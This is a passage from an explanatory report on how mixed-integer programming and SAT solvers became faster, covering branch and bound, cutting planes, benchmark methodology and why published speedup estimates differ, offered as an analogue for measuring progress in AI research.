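# Speedups in mixed-integer programming and SAT solvers, divided by technique, as an analogue for progress in AI

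## What do these solvers do, and why compare their progress with AI's?

Mixed-integer programming solvers and SAT solvers are programs that search for solutions to problems with far too many possible combinations to check one by one. An airline might use a mixed-integer programming solver to assign crews to flights, and a package manager might use a SAT solver to find software packages that work together on one computer. Both kinds of solver have become far faster since the early 1990s, partly because computers improved and partly because the programs did. Since many old versions still run, researchers can test a solver from the 1990s and a recent one on the same machine to measure how much the programs themselves contributed. They can also switch off a single technique and measure how much the solver slows down. That makes solvers a possible analogue for AI, where people want to know which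 improvements caused the progress and how much each contributed.

### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function (a weighted sum of variables) under linear constraints, where the variables can take fractional values. A familiar example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. The variables are the amounts of each food, the weights are the prices, and each nutrient adds a constraint. George Dantzig proposed the simplex algorithm, still a main method for solving LPs, in 1947. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the algorithm's first application to a non-trivial problem was a diet problem with 77 variables, which took 120 man-days to solve. By 2012 people were solving LPs with several hundred thousand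 variables without difficulty.

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the MIT lecture *Integer Programming*, Wu (2026) gives the example of a company choosing which warehouses to operate. Each warehouse has a variable that is 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut, but the quantities shipped to customers may be fractional. The company wants to minimize its total running and transport costs while filling every customer's order and shipping only from open warehouses.

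Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, which describes a release of the open-source solver SCIP, write the general form like this:

minimise cᵀx, subject to Ax ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, with xᵢ a whole number for every i in I

Here x is the list of variables and c their costs. A and b hold the numbers in the constraints, ℓ and u are lower and upper limits, and I identifies the variables that must be whole numbers. Removing the last condition, which requires those whole numbers, gives the LP relaxation, an ordinary linear program. The relaxation allows every solution to the original problem as well as fractional ones, so its optimum is at least as good as the original's and bounds what any solution to the original can achieve.

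### Branch and bound

MIP solvers build on branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and discards any case whose bound shows it cannot beat the best solution found so far. Wu works through an example small enough to follow by hand: maximise 5x + 8y, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers, x + y ≤ 6 and 5x + 9y ≤ 45.

The relaxation has its optimum at x = 2.25 and y = 3.75, with a value of 41.25. Any whole-number solution must have a whole-number value here, so the answer is at most 41. Rounding to the nearest whole-number point, x = 2 and y = 4, breaks the second constraint, because it gives 46 and the limit is 45. In any whole-number solution, y is either at most 3 or at least 4, so the search can treat these as two separate cases. It solves the relaxation of each and splits again where a variable is still fractional.

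| Case | Optimum of the relaxation | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | x = 2.25, y = 3.75 | 41.25 | Split on y |
| y ≥ 4 | x = 1.8, y = 4 | 41 | Split on x |
| y ≥ 4, x ≥ 2 | None | – | Impossible, close |
| y ≥ 4, x ≤ 1 | x = 1, y = 4.44 | 40.56 | Split on y again |
| y = 4, x ≤ 1 | x = 1, y = 4 | 37 | Whole numbers: first solution |
| y ≥ 5, x ≤ 1 | x = 0, y = 5 | 40 | Whole numbers: new best |
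| y ≤ 3 | x = 3, y = 3 | 39 | Cannot beat 40, close |

In the last row, the bound shows that no solution with y ≤ 3 can be worth more than 39. The search has already found a solution worth 40, so it can drop the whole case without exploring it further. (The optimum there happens to be in whole numbers, but the search would have dropped the case even if it had been fractional.) No case is left open, which proves that 40 is the best possible value.

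That took seven linear programs. A teaching handout, *Branch-and-Bound Example 2*, treats the same problem but splits on x first and goes through nine cases, so the order of the splits matters even with two variables. After three relaxations, though, the handout's route has a solution worth 39 and a proof that no solution exceeds 41. Many users would stop there, since a good solution with a small gap to the bound is often enough in practice.

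### SAT and backtracking

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether true/false values exist that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", of which at least one must hold. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, use a formula with four clauses, which looks like this with letters for the variables:

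(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or not C) and (not A or B) and (B or C)

Suppose A, B and C are software packages and "true" means "installed". The first clause then means that at least one of the three must be installed, and the second means that at most two can be. The third means that A requires B, and the fourth means that the computer needs B or C.

The standard method of the early 1990s was plain backtracking, or DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what the guess forces, and undoes its latest guess when some clause can no longer hold. Say it starts by guessing that C is true, which satisfies the first and fourth clauses. Next it guesses that A is true. The third clause can now hold only if B is true, so the solver sets B to true. Filling in the only value a clause still permits is called unit propagation. But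 with A, B and C all true, the second clause fails. The solver goes back to its guess about A and makes it false, which satisfies the second and third clauses. The formula is satisfiable, and B can take either value.

With three variables, the dead end wasted almost no work. In a large formula, plain backtracking can run into the same conflict repeatedly in different parts of the search because it keeps no record of what went wrong. Clause learning addresses this by adding a new clause after each dead end to rule out its cause. Solvers built on it are called CDCL (conflict-driven clause learning) solvers.

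### Why the size of the search matters so much

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. That is 8 for the package example, and for 300 variables it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved every formula in polynomial time (no more than some fixed power of the formula's length) could be used to solve every problem in the large class called NP in polynomial time too. In practice, solvers do much better than this suggests. Around 2000, they were already handling formulas from hardware checking with tens of thousands of variables. They did this by skipping most of the tree, which is the branching set of cases.

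Running time is roughly the number of cases visited times the time spent on each. Code that handles each case twice as fast halves the running time of every problem, easy or hard. A technique that makes one guess in ten unnecessary shrinks a full search with n variables from 2ⁿ cases to 2^(0.9n), which is a gain of 32 times with 50 variables, about 1,000 times with 100, and about a million times with 200. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that its size changes with the difficulty of the problem (or, in AI, with the computing power used), so any figure for it has to be given along with the problems it was measured on.

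*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes an extreme case, a customer's model with only 51 variables, all of them whole numbers without limits. After 1.4 days and 32 million cases, neither the best solution nor the bound had improved. Bixby reduced the difficulty to one constraint, 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Two whole numbers cannot add up to a half, so dividing by two and rounding down gives x + y ≤ 0 before any search begins. This is a small example of presolve, which rewrites a problem into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. Without it, branch and bound never finishes here, however fast the computer, because each split leaves new fractional solutions further out. Cutting planes, extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones, also reduce the size of the search tree.

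In practice, most methods that shrink the tree add time at each case, and some improvements visit more cases but spend less time on each. When Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP 10.0 with SCIP 9.0, the new version visited slightly more cases on average (2,659 against 2,614) but finished about 2% sooner. On problems that needed at least 100 seconds, it was 8% faster.

### How to measure a speedup

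The speedup from one solver version to another is the old running time divided by the new one, measured on the same machine and the same set of specific problems, called instances. In the best-known test of this kind, in 2007, Bixby recompiled twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX for a set of identical computers and ran each version on 1,892 real-world models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run. Runs that reached the limit counted as 30,000 seconds, so the test understates the speedup on models that only the newer version could solve.

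Averaging the results needs some care. In an ordinary average of running times a few slow instances swamp everything else. A geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root, avoids that but gives very short runs too much say. The usual compromise is the shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant s to each time t before averaging and subtracts it afterwards:

((t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s))^(1/n) − s

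If an old solver finishes two instances in 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and a new one finishes them in 0.01 and 1,000 seconds, the new solver is 3.2 times as fast by the plain geometric mean, though no user would notice the difference. With the one-second shift that Hojny and colleagues use, the speedup is about 1.05. They also run each of their 349 mixed-integer instances with three different random seeds, because luck in the search can easily hide a difference of a few per cent.

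Researchers mostly use ablation to divide a speedup among techniques. They switch off one component, leave the rest on, and measure how much performance falls. This measures the component's value when all the others are present. If two techniques eliminate the same cases, removing either one reduces performance only slightly, even if removing both would reduce it severely.

### The question about AI

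Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in *Import AI 455* whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or like Lego. If progress is a sum of many small improvements that people can test separately, then research may divide into small tasks, and AI systems that do those tasks well could automate a large part of it. Success on small tasks is weaker evidence that AI can automate research if progress depends on rare large ideas, because a system could be excellent at tuning and testing and still never produce such an idea. Clark thinks the field advances mostly through methodical engineering, in which researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat, with an occasional idea that changes what is possible, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

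Recent tests of AI systems are consistent with both readings. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight fixed research problems, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents the harder job of inventing a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. A test of one technique is weak evidence, but such a gap is what one would expect if coming up with large ideas is a separate skill. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing at about twice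 their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution.

Solvers are useful here because researchers can still run many of the old ones and compare them directly. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, got 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 running on the same hardware. Old solvers can be hard to find and run. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compare the search for old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of one important solver, siege, seems to be lost, and they could not get another, BerkMin, to run on a modern system, though Biere, Fleury and colleagues later did.

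The test problems are mostly public too. SAT solvers have shared an input format since 1993 and have had regular competitions since 2002. MIP researchers have a public collection called MIPLIB, though Bixby's 1,892 models came from a separate library built over almost twenty years from academic and industrial sources. Public problems have a drawback, because developers tune new solvers on the problems of past competitions. Biere and colleagues acknowledge this and responded by testing on six sets of problems spanning two decades.

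The solvers' answers can also be checked. Anyone can put a proposed assignment into a formula and see whether every clause holds. A claim that no solution exists is harder to verify, but modern SAT solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check. One famous proof took up 200 terabytes. MIP solvers are behind SAT solvers here, because nearly all of them calculate with rounded numbers and accept small errors. SCIP did not get an exact mode, with certificates that independent programs can check, until version 10.0.

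## How much faster did mixed-integer solvers become on the same machine, and why do the measurements differ so much?

Published estimates of how much faster mixed-integer solvers became on a fixed machine range from about 5 times to more than a million times. The estimates vary partly because the studies cover different years and different problems. But two of them, 67.9 times and 29,530 times, compare the same two versions of CPLEX under the same time limit. These two differ because they were calculated with different treatments of unfinished runs, which also distort most other figures in the field.

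### Linear programs

Unfinished runs matter less for linear programs, because an old solver usually finishes eventually. Bixby found that the LP code in CPLEX was about 3,300 times faster in 2004 than in 1988 on the same machine. Machines became about 1,600 times faster in those years, so the combined speedup was more than five million times.

For each model, Bixby ran primal simplex, dual simplex and a barrier method, and counted only the fastest time. Primal simplex, Dantzig's original method, moves along the edges of the region that the constraints allow. Dual simplex works towards that region from outside, and barrier methods go through its interior. By 2012 primal simplex was rarely the fastest, so part of the 3,300-fold speedup comes from having more good methods to choose from.

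Even a single algorithm could become much faster. Bixby used primal simplex to solve a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, running each version of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4. CPLEX 1.0 (1988) needed 29.8 days, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) needed 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0 (2003) needed 59.1 seconds, which made it about 43,500 times faster than CPLEX 1.0. Bixby says one of the main advances of the period was much better linear algebra for large models in which each constraint involves only a few variables.

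Most models gained far less than this one. Bixby tested 677 LPs and found an average speedup of only 2.3 from 1997 to 2001, though it was over 20 on models with more than 500,000 constraints, as Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) recount in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*.

LP progress then slowed. Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers of about 2001 with the best of 2020 on one machine and found a speedup of about nine times. Often a given algorithm in a given solver had not become faster, but the fastest choice in 2020 was faster than the fastest in 2001. The size of solvable problems grew more than speed did. One LP with 29 million variables took CPLEX 139 days in 2009, and newer solvers on a much larger machine finish it in 16.5 hours.

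### Direct comparisons of mixed-integer solvers

Koch and colleagues summarise the older evidence on mixed-integer programs, most of which again concerns CPLEX. Bixby and others (2004) compared CPLEX 5.0 with CPLEX 8.0 on 758 models. The average speedup was about 12, but it was 528 on models that the older version needed more than 27 hours to solve. Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) compared version 8.0 with version 12.5 on 2,928 models and found a speedup of 4.71 overall and 78.6 on models that were hard for version 8.0. Lodi (2010) compared version 1.2, the first that could handle whole-number variables, with version 11.0 and found an average speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models.

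The overall averages are low partly because a large test set contains many models that both versions solve quickly. Timeouts also lower the averages, because a run that times out is counted as taking exactly the time limit. In Achterberg and Wunderling's test, the old version hit the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the new one on 87.

Koch and colleagues wanted to measure the whole field, so they compared virtual best solvers, which are imaginary solvers that use the fastest of several real ones for each instance. Suppose one solver needs 1 second for the first problem and 100 for the second, while another needs 100 and 1. Each has a geometric mean of 10 seconds, but the virtual best solver's geometric mean is 1 second. The effect is large in practice. On an earlier public test set, the three main commercial solvers had about the same average time, but the fastest could beat the slowest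 by a factor of 1,000 on single instances.

For mixed-integer problems, the old group was the commercial solvers CPLEX 7.0 (2000) and Xpress 14.10 (2002), and the new group was CPLEX 12.10, Xpress 8.11 and Gurobi 9.0, from 2019 and 2020. All ran on the same modern computer. On the 105 instances that both groups solved within 24 hours, the new group was about 50 times faster, equivalent to a speedup of 22% a year for twenty years. The new group solved each of those instances in less than three minutes.

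The design slightly favours the new solvers in two ways. Koch and colleagues ran each new solver once on a single processor core and once on up to eight, and kept the better time. For each instance, they therefore compared the best of six runs with new solvers to the best of two with old ones. Part of the gain from using eight cores also comes from hardware, although it takes new software to use them.

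However, the factor of 50 leaves out most of the test set. MIPLIB 2017, the current edition of the public collection, has 240 benchmark instances, and no old solver finished 149 of them within a day. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those instances and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

| Study | Solvers compared | Models | Time limit | Average speedup | On hard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
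| Bixby and others (2004) | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 (1997, 2002) | 758 | 27 hours or more | 12 | 528 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 (2002, 2012) | 2,928 | 10,000 s | 4.71 | up to 78.6 |
| Lodi (2010) | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 (1991, 2007) | 1,734 | 30,000 s | 67.9 | – |
| Bixby (2012) | CPLEX 1.2 to 11.0, release by release | 1,852 or 1,892 | 30,000 s | 29,530 | – |
| Koch and colleagues (2022) | Best of 2000–2002 and best of 2019–2020 | 105 that both finished | 24 hours for old solvers | 50 | 149 more solved only by new |

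### How the same two versions came out at 67.9 and at 29,530

Bixby's test, described earlier, ran twelve versions of CPLEX on identical machines. (The 2012 article gives 1,892 models, while slides about the test give 1,852, the number also used for Lodi's count of solved models.) Lodi compared the first version with the last, while Bixby compared each version with the next and multiplied the eleven results. For each pair, Bixby used only the models that at least one of the two versions solved, and entered 30,000 seconds where the other failed.

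A small example shows what this does. Three versions, A, B and C, run on four models with a limit of 10,000 seconds:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 s |
| 2 | unfinished | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| 3 | unfinished | unfinished | 1,000 s |
| 4 | unfinished | unfinished | unfinished |

A direct comparison of A and C, with 10,000 seconds entered for every unfinished run, gives ratios of 100, 100, 10 and 1, with a geometric mean of 17.8. Bixby's method uses models 1 and 2 for the step from A to B, and models 1, 2 and 3 for the step from B to C. Each step gives a factor of 10, and the two multiply to 100.

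The whole difference comes from leaving out models that neither version in a pair finished. Each of those has a ratio of 1, so including it lowers the average. With all four models kept in both steps, the factors are 3.16 and 5.62, and their product is again 17.8. The product always matches for geometric means over a fixed set of models, because the intermediate times cancel.

If a release is g times faster than the previous one over all N models, and at least one of the two versions solves n of them, then leaving out the rest raises the measured speedup to g^(N/n). CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15.0% of the 1,852 models, and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1%, so the exponent falls from nearly 7 for the earliest releases to about 1.5 by version 11.0. Leaving out unsolved models therefore raises the early speedups most. Bixby reports a speedup of 3.1 from version 1.2 to 2.1. If those two versions together solved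 20% of the models, the speedup over all models would be only 1.25.

The exponent must average about 2.4 to turn 67.9 into 29,530. It would do so if a typical pair of versions solved 41% of the models, which is the midpoint between 15.0% and 67.1%. The match is rough, since the gains were uneven and Lodi's average covers 1,734 models rather than 1,852. The calculation also assumes that Lodi kept models that neither version solved. This seems safe if the 1,734 come from the same collection, because the two versions together can have solved at most 1,521 of its models. The treatment of unfinished models is therefore enough to explain the entire gap.

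Nobody observed the running times that would show which figure is closer to the truth. The recorded times in the example would be the same in two different cases. If every release really made every model ten times faster, A would need 100,000 seconds for model 3, and the right answer is 100. If A and B would both have finished model 3 just after the limit, and model 4 never became any faster, the right answer is 17.8.

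Lodi's figure is best read as a lower bound. It leaves out any progress on models that neither version solved and understates progress on those that only the new version solved. Bixby's 29,530 is an extrapolation, which he calls "projected". It holds only if the gains of the early 1990s, measured on the few models that could be solved then, carried over to the harder ones that could be solved later. A direct comparison with a limit of 30,000 seconds could hardly have produced this figure, because the old version would have had to fail on practically every model and the new one solve each in about a second.

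Later estimates extend the same chain. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports a factor of 55,000 up to CPLEX 12.2 and combines it with faster machines to get about 100 million. Bixby extended the chain with Gurobi, whose first version was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, and reached 1.1 million by 2015 and 1.3 million by 2017 from software alone. The factors in the chain are uncertain. In 2012 Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2, but slides from 2015 give 12.8 for the same versions, and Bixby's slides from 2017 give 9.3. A change of test models could by itself explain these differences, and an error in any factor carries over into the product.

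In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk on the history of public solver tests, Mittelmann puts the historic speedup at a factor of a trillion. At that ratio, a problem that now takes one second would once have taken more than 30,000 years, so no one has measured the speedup directly by timing an old solver on such a problem.

### Time limits and penalties

Koch and colleagues calculated the speedup on MIPLIB 2017 with different time limits and different penalties for unfinished runs, and showed how much the treatment of timeouts can change the result. A common scoring rule called PAR10 counts a timeout as ten times the limit, and PAR100 counts it as a hundred times the limit.

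| Time limit | Timeout counts as the limit | Ten times the limit | A hundred times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers and instances are the same throughout. If only the old solvers fail on a share p of the models, multiplying the time recorded for each failure by a penalty k multiplies the geometric mean speedup by k^p. With p at 0.7 and k at 10, the speedup grows about fivefold from the penalty alone, which is very close to the steps in the table's lower row.

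A longer time limit has almost the same effect, because few runs that are unfinished after an hour or two finish later. There were only 14 instances on which the old solvers needed more than two hours but less than 24. The other unfinished runs stay unfinished and simply count for 24 times as much. (With p at 0.7, that should raise the speedup about ninefold, and it did, from 37 to 335.)

Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor of 50 on instances that both old and new solvers finished separately from the 62% of instances that only the new solvers could solve. This seems the soundest practice. The first number is a real ratio of running times, though it covers only the problems that were easy enough for the old solvers. The second covers the rest without assuming running times for them.

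A short time limit distorts results in the other direction. *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* (Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, 2016) compared successive versions of SCIP and its predecessor SIP on 87 instances. SIP came out about five times slower than SCIP 3.0, but the time limit capped the measured slowdown at roughly that factor, so a solver that solved nothing would have scored about the same. The number of instances solved separates the two much better, since SIP solved fewer than 20 and SCIP 3.0 solved 65.

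### Hardware against algorithms

To measure the hardware gain alone, Koch and colleagues borrowed a Pentium III from around 2001 and ran an old version of CPLEX on both that machine and a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47. A second test, on network flow problems, gave a factor of 20, but about half that when other work kept the rest of the processor busy. With a factor of 20 for hardware and 50 for software, mixed-integer solving became about 1,000 times faster in two decades. For linear programs, the combined speedup was about 180 times.

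Bixby asked whether it would be better to run today's solver on a machine from 1991 or a solver from 1991 on today's machine. By the 2015 estimate, the modern solver on the old machine is about 400 times faster, and the 2017 slides put the factor at about 300. But this result depends on the chained figure. A factor of 400 with a software gain of 1.1 million implies that machines became nearly 3,000 times faster. If Lodi's 67.9 replaces the 29,530, the software gain shrinks to about 2,600 and the two options are about equally fast.

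Comparing the two factors still understates the software's contribution, because a faster machine lets a solver finish very few additional problems. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch moved SIP from a 1990s workstation to a computer about 30 times faster. With a one-hour limit, it solved only about five more of the 59 instances. This fits the exponential growth of the search tree, since a full search at 30 times the speed can handle only about five more yes/no variables.

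Individual instances show where the software gains come from. These times combine the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the i7, so about a factor of 20 in each is hardware:

| Instance | Cases searched, old | Cases searched, new | Time, old | Time, new | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 s | 3.5 s | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
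| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The largest speedups came on instances whose search trees became much smaller, and on neos1171737 the new solvers didn't need to branch at all. But air05 was solved about ten times faster, excluding hardware gains, even though the solvers searched slightly more cases than before, so faster work on each case also mattered.

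Koch and colleagues point out that hardware and software are now improving in somewhat different ways. Chip makers mainly add cores, which help a solver process many cases at once, while most of the new techniques are meant to leave few cases to process. Of the 339 instances in the study, the old solvers finished 2 without branching and the new ones finished 25.

### Which problems go into the test

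Dropping easy models from a test set raises the measured speedup. IBM (2020), which owns CPLEX, compared version 12.10 with version 12.9 on 1,465 mixed-integer models with quadratic terms. The new version was 1.28 times faster across all of them, 1.47 times faster on the 775 that took more than a second, and 1.92 times faster on the 450 that took more than ten seconds. Bixby's test set also had 559 "easy" models removed before the runs began.

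Public collections are filtered in a similar way. For the 2010 edition of MIPLIB, the organisers removed any instance that one of two open-source solvers could finish in less than a minute, and required that at least one existing solver could finish each benchmark instance. For the next edition, *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues chose 240 benchmark instances from 5,721. A set that leaves out problems that are easy for current solvers and keeps those they can just about solve will contain many that older solvers could not solve.

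There is also an opposite bias, which understates progress. People write models that they expect their solver to handle, so collections contain few problems of the kinds that nobody can solve yet. Gains on those kinds don't show up until someone starts submitting them.

Developers have also used the MIPLIB instances for years to tune their solvers, and Koch and colleagues think this may lead their own study to overstate progress. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) shows how much tuning can achieve. It left the 2019 version of CPLEX unchanged and adapted only its settings to a collection of problems that included MIPLIB 2017. The adapted solver then finished 232 of the 240 benchmark instances, more than any other solver in the comparison, and had the best average time. Adapted settings may also help on new problems, but a test on the problems used for tuning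 can't show that.

Tuning doesn't solve every instance, though. Five from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite years of effort by people who knew which instances they were.

### Luck

Reordering a model's constraints doesn't change the problem mathematically, but it can change the running time a great deal. A solver constantly has to choose between options that look equally good, such as two variables to split on, and the order of rows and columns or a rounding error in the last digit can settle the tie. A different choice near the top of the search tree leads to a different search below it. Researchers call this performance variability. When Koch, Martin and Pfetsch experimented with CPLEX 5.0.1, every change in the compiler's options changed the number of cases searched.

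To see whether this variability had grown or shrunk, Koch and colleagues took the instances that both generations of solvers could solve and shuffled the rows and columns of each in ten ways. They scored how much the size of the search tree varied, with zero meaning no variation. The average score fell from 0.138 for the old solvers to 0.070 for the new ones on one core, but only to 0.114 for the new ones on eight cores.

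Most of this luck cancels out in an average over a thousand models, but not when researchers select hard models by the old solver's times. For example, suppose two equally good solvers each need 10 seconds on a random half of their runs and 1,000 seconds on the other half. If we keep only the models on which the first solver took 1,000 seconds, the second will seem ten times faster in the geometric mean, even though it is no better. The factors of 528 and 78.6 for hard models both come from selections of this kind, so some part of each is probably luck. But a factor of 528 is far too large to be luck alone, and it fits with techniques that shrink the tree, whose gains depend on scale.

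### Has progress continued since 2020?

It has, though the public record for the leading solvers has become patchy. Many commercial licences forbid users to publish comparisons, and some of the main solvers were absent from public benchmarks for years. Meanwhile, new competitors have arrived. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some solvers from Chinese companies now rank among the best in Hans Mittelmann's LP and mixed-integer benchmarks at Arizona State University. One of them, COPT, was first released in 2019.

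The most recent results on Mittelmann's site come from GAMS, a company that makes software for writing optimisation models. In October 2026 it ran the latest versions of the solvers on 233 MIPLIB 2017 instances, with ten minutes for each. GAMS gets around the licences by merging three commercial solvers, COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, into virtual ones. Its main measure is how soon a solver finds good solutions. At each moment, the score is the relative distance between the best solution so far and the true optimum, or 2 if there is no solution yet. GAMS averages this score over the ten minutes, and a lower average is better.

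| Solver | Average score | Proved optimal, of 233 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three commercial solvers on each instance | 0.0044 | 212 |
| cuOpt, on a graphics processor | 0.0088 | 86 |
| Mean of the three commercial solvers | 0.0122 | 180 |
| HiGHS, open source | 0.0447 | 128 |
| SCIP, open source, one core | 0.0609 | 82 |

cuOpt is a new open-source solver from NVIDIA that uses a graphics processor (GPU). When Koch and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs, because these chips are best at dense blocks of arithmetic and solvers mostly handle tables full of zeros. cuOpt now finds good solutions faster than the average commercial solver. Its April 2026 release cut its average score from 0.0887 to 0.0426 (lower is better) on the same GPU, so the gain came from software alone.

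cuOpt is much weaker at proving optimality. HiGHS, which runs on ordinary processor cores, did so on 50% more instances. Running cuOpt on a far more expensive NVIDIA machine improved its average score only from 0.0088 to 0.0076, and the number of proofs went from 86 to 85. Bixby's and Lodi's figures measure the time to a proved optimum, and by that measure GPUs have not yet brought mixed-integer programming a visible gain, although they already have for users who need a good schedule within a minute. GAMS ran each solver only once per instance, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

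It is hard to extract a speedup for commercial solvers since 2020 from these numbers. The counts in Koch and colleagues' study imply that the best solvers of 2020 together finished about 210 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 instances within ten minutes. The figure for 2026 is 212 of 233, but on a different computer, without Gurobi, and without the instances that have no solution. So few instances are left to gain that the count can rise only slightly, however much faster the best solvers have become.

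## How do cutting planes and presolve shorten the search?

Cutting planes and presolve both rewrite a problem so that its LP relaxation comes closer to the whole-number answer. The closer it comes, the sooner the solver can use a bound to rule out each case. Sometimes the optimum of the first relaxation is already in whole numbers, so no search is needed. A solver's other main components choose better splits, find good solutions sooner, or solve each relaxation faster.

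### A cut that replaces a search

Suppose three variables can each be 0 or 1, and we want to maximise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ subject to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 3. The relaxation has a maximum of 1.5, for instance at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, x₃ = 0. Dividing the constraint by 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. The sum must be a whole number, so we can lower the limit to 1. The new constraint is a cutting plane because it removes every fractional solution worth more than 1 but no whole-number solution. The relaxation now has its optimum at a point such as (1, 0, 0), and the search ends without any splits.

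Without the cut, branch and bound makes slow progress. If it sets x₂ to 0, the other two variables can still add up to 1.5. If it sets x₂ to 1, another can still be 0.5. The bound stays at 1.5 until the search has fixed almost everything, which takes 11 linear programs. The general version has an odd number n of variables and a limit of n. *Complexity of optimizing over the integers* (2021) reports that one rounding cut is still enough, while branch and bound on single variables needs at least 2^((n−1)/2) steps, or about a million billion for 101 variables.

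(A solver that knows the objective must be a whole number can also round the bound of 1.5 down to 1 and stop. But this no longer works if the variables have slightly different weights, such as 1, 1.01 and 1.02. The cut still does.)

Splitting works better on other problems. One example is finding the highest point with whole-number coordinates in a tall, thin triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, h). One split on the horizontal coordinate leaves only the two bottom corners. Each rounding cut lowers the peak only a little, so the number of cuts needed grows at least in proportion to h. *Complexity of optimizing over the integers* shows that some families of problems take exponentially many steps with either method alone but only polynomially many with both. Modern solvers combine the two in a method called branch and cut.

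### Gomory's cuts

The first cut was easy to spot because all the coefficients were equal. In the late 1950s Ralph Gomory found a way to produce a cut mechanically from any fractional optimum. It works well on the two-variable problem from earlier: maximise 5x + 8y, where x + y ≤ 6 and 5x + 9y ≤ 45. Let s = 6 − x − y and t = 45 − 5x − 9y be the unused parts of the two limits. Both are whole numbers and neither can be negative. At the relaxation's optimum, x = 2.25 and y = 3.75, both are zero. Solving the two equations for x gives

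x + 2.25s − 0.25t = 2.25

Moving everything that must be a whole number to the right gives

0.25s − 0.25t = 0.25 + (2 − x − 2s)

The bracket is a whole number, so the left side is either at least 0.25 or at most −0.75. In the first case s must be at least 1, and in the second t must be at least 3. Either way,

s + t/3 ≥ 1

In terms of x and y, the cut is 2x + 3y ≤ 15. The old optimum violates it, since 2 × 2.25 + 3 × 3.75 = 15.75. With the cut added, the relaxation's optimum is x = 0, y = 5, with a value of 40. Finding this answer and proving it optimal took two linear programs, compared with seven for branch and bound.

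The general rule starts from a row x + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … = b, in which x must be a whole number and every sⱼ is zero at the current optimum. Let f₀ be the fractional part of b and fⱼ that of aⱼ. (The fractional part of −0.25 is 0.75, its distance above −1.) The Gomory mixed-integer cut is g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … ≥ 1, with these weights:

| sⱼ | Condition | Weight gⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Must be a whole number | fⱼ ≤ f₀ | fⱼ / f₀ |
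| Must be a whole number | fⱼ > f₀ | (1 − fⱼ) / (1 − f₀) |
| May be fractional | aⱼ ≥ 0 | aⱼ / f₀ |
| May be fractional | aⱼ < 0 | −aⱼ / (1 − f₀) |

At the current optimum the left side of the cut is zero, so the cut always removes that point.

This is Gomory's second version, from 1960. His first, presented in 1958, rounds every coefficient down. From the same row it gives only 4x + 7y ≤ 35, which lowers the bound from 41.25 to 41. Cornuéjols (2012), in *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts*, stresses a second advantage of the 1960 version, that it also works when some variables may be fractional.

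### Mixed-integer rounding and knapsack covers

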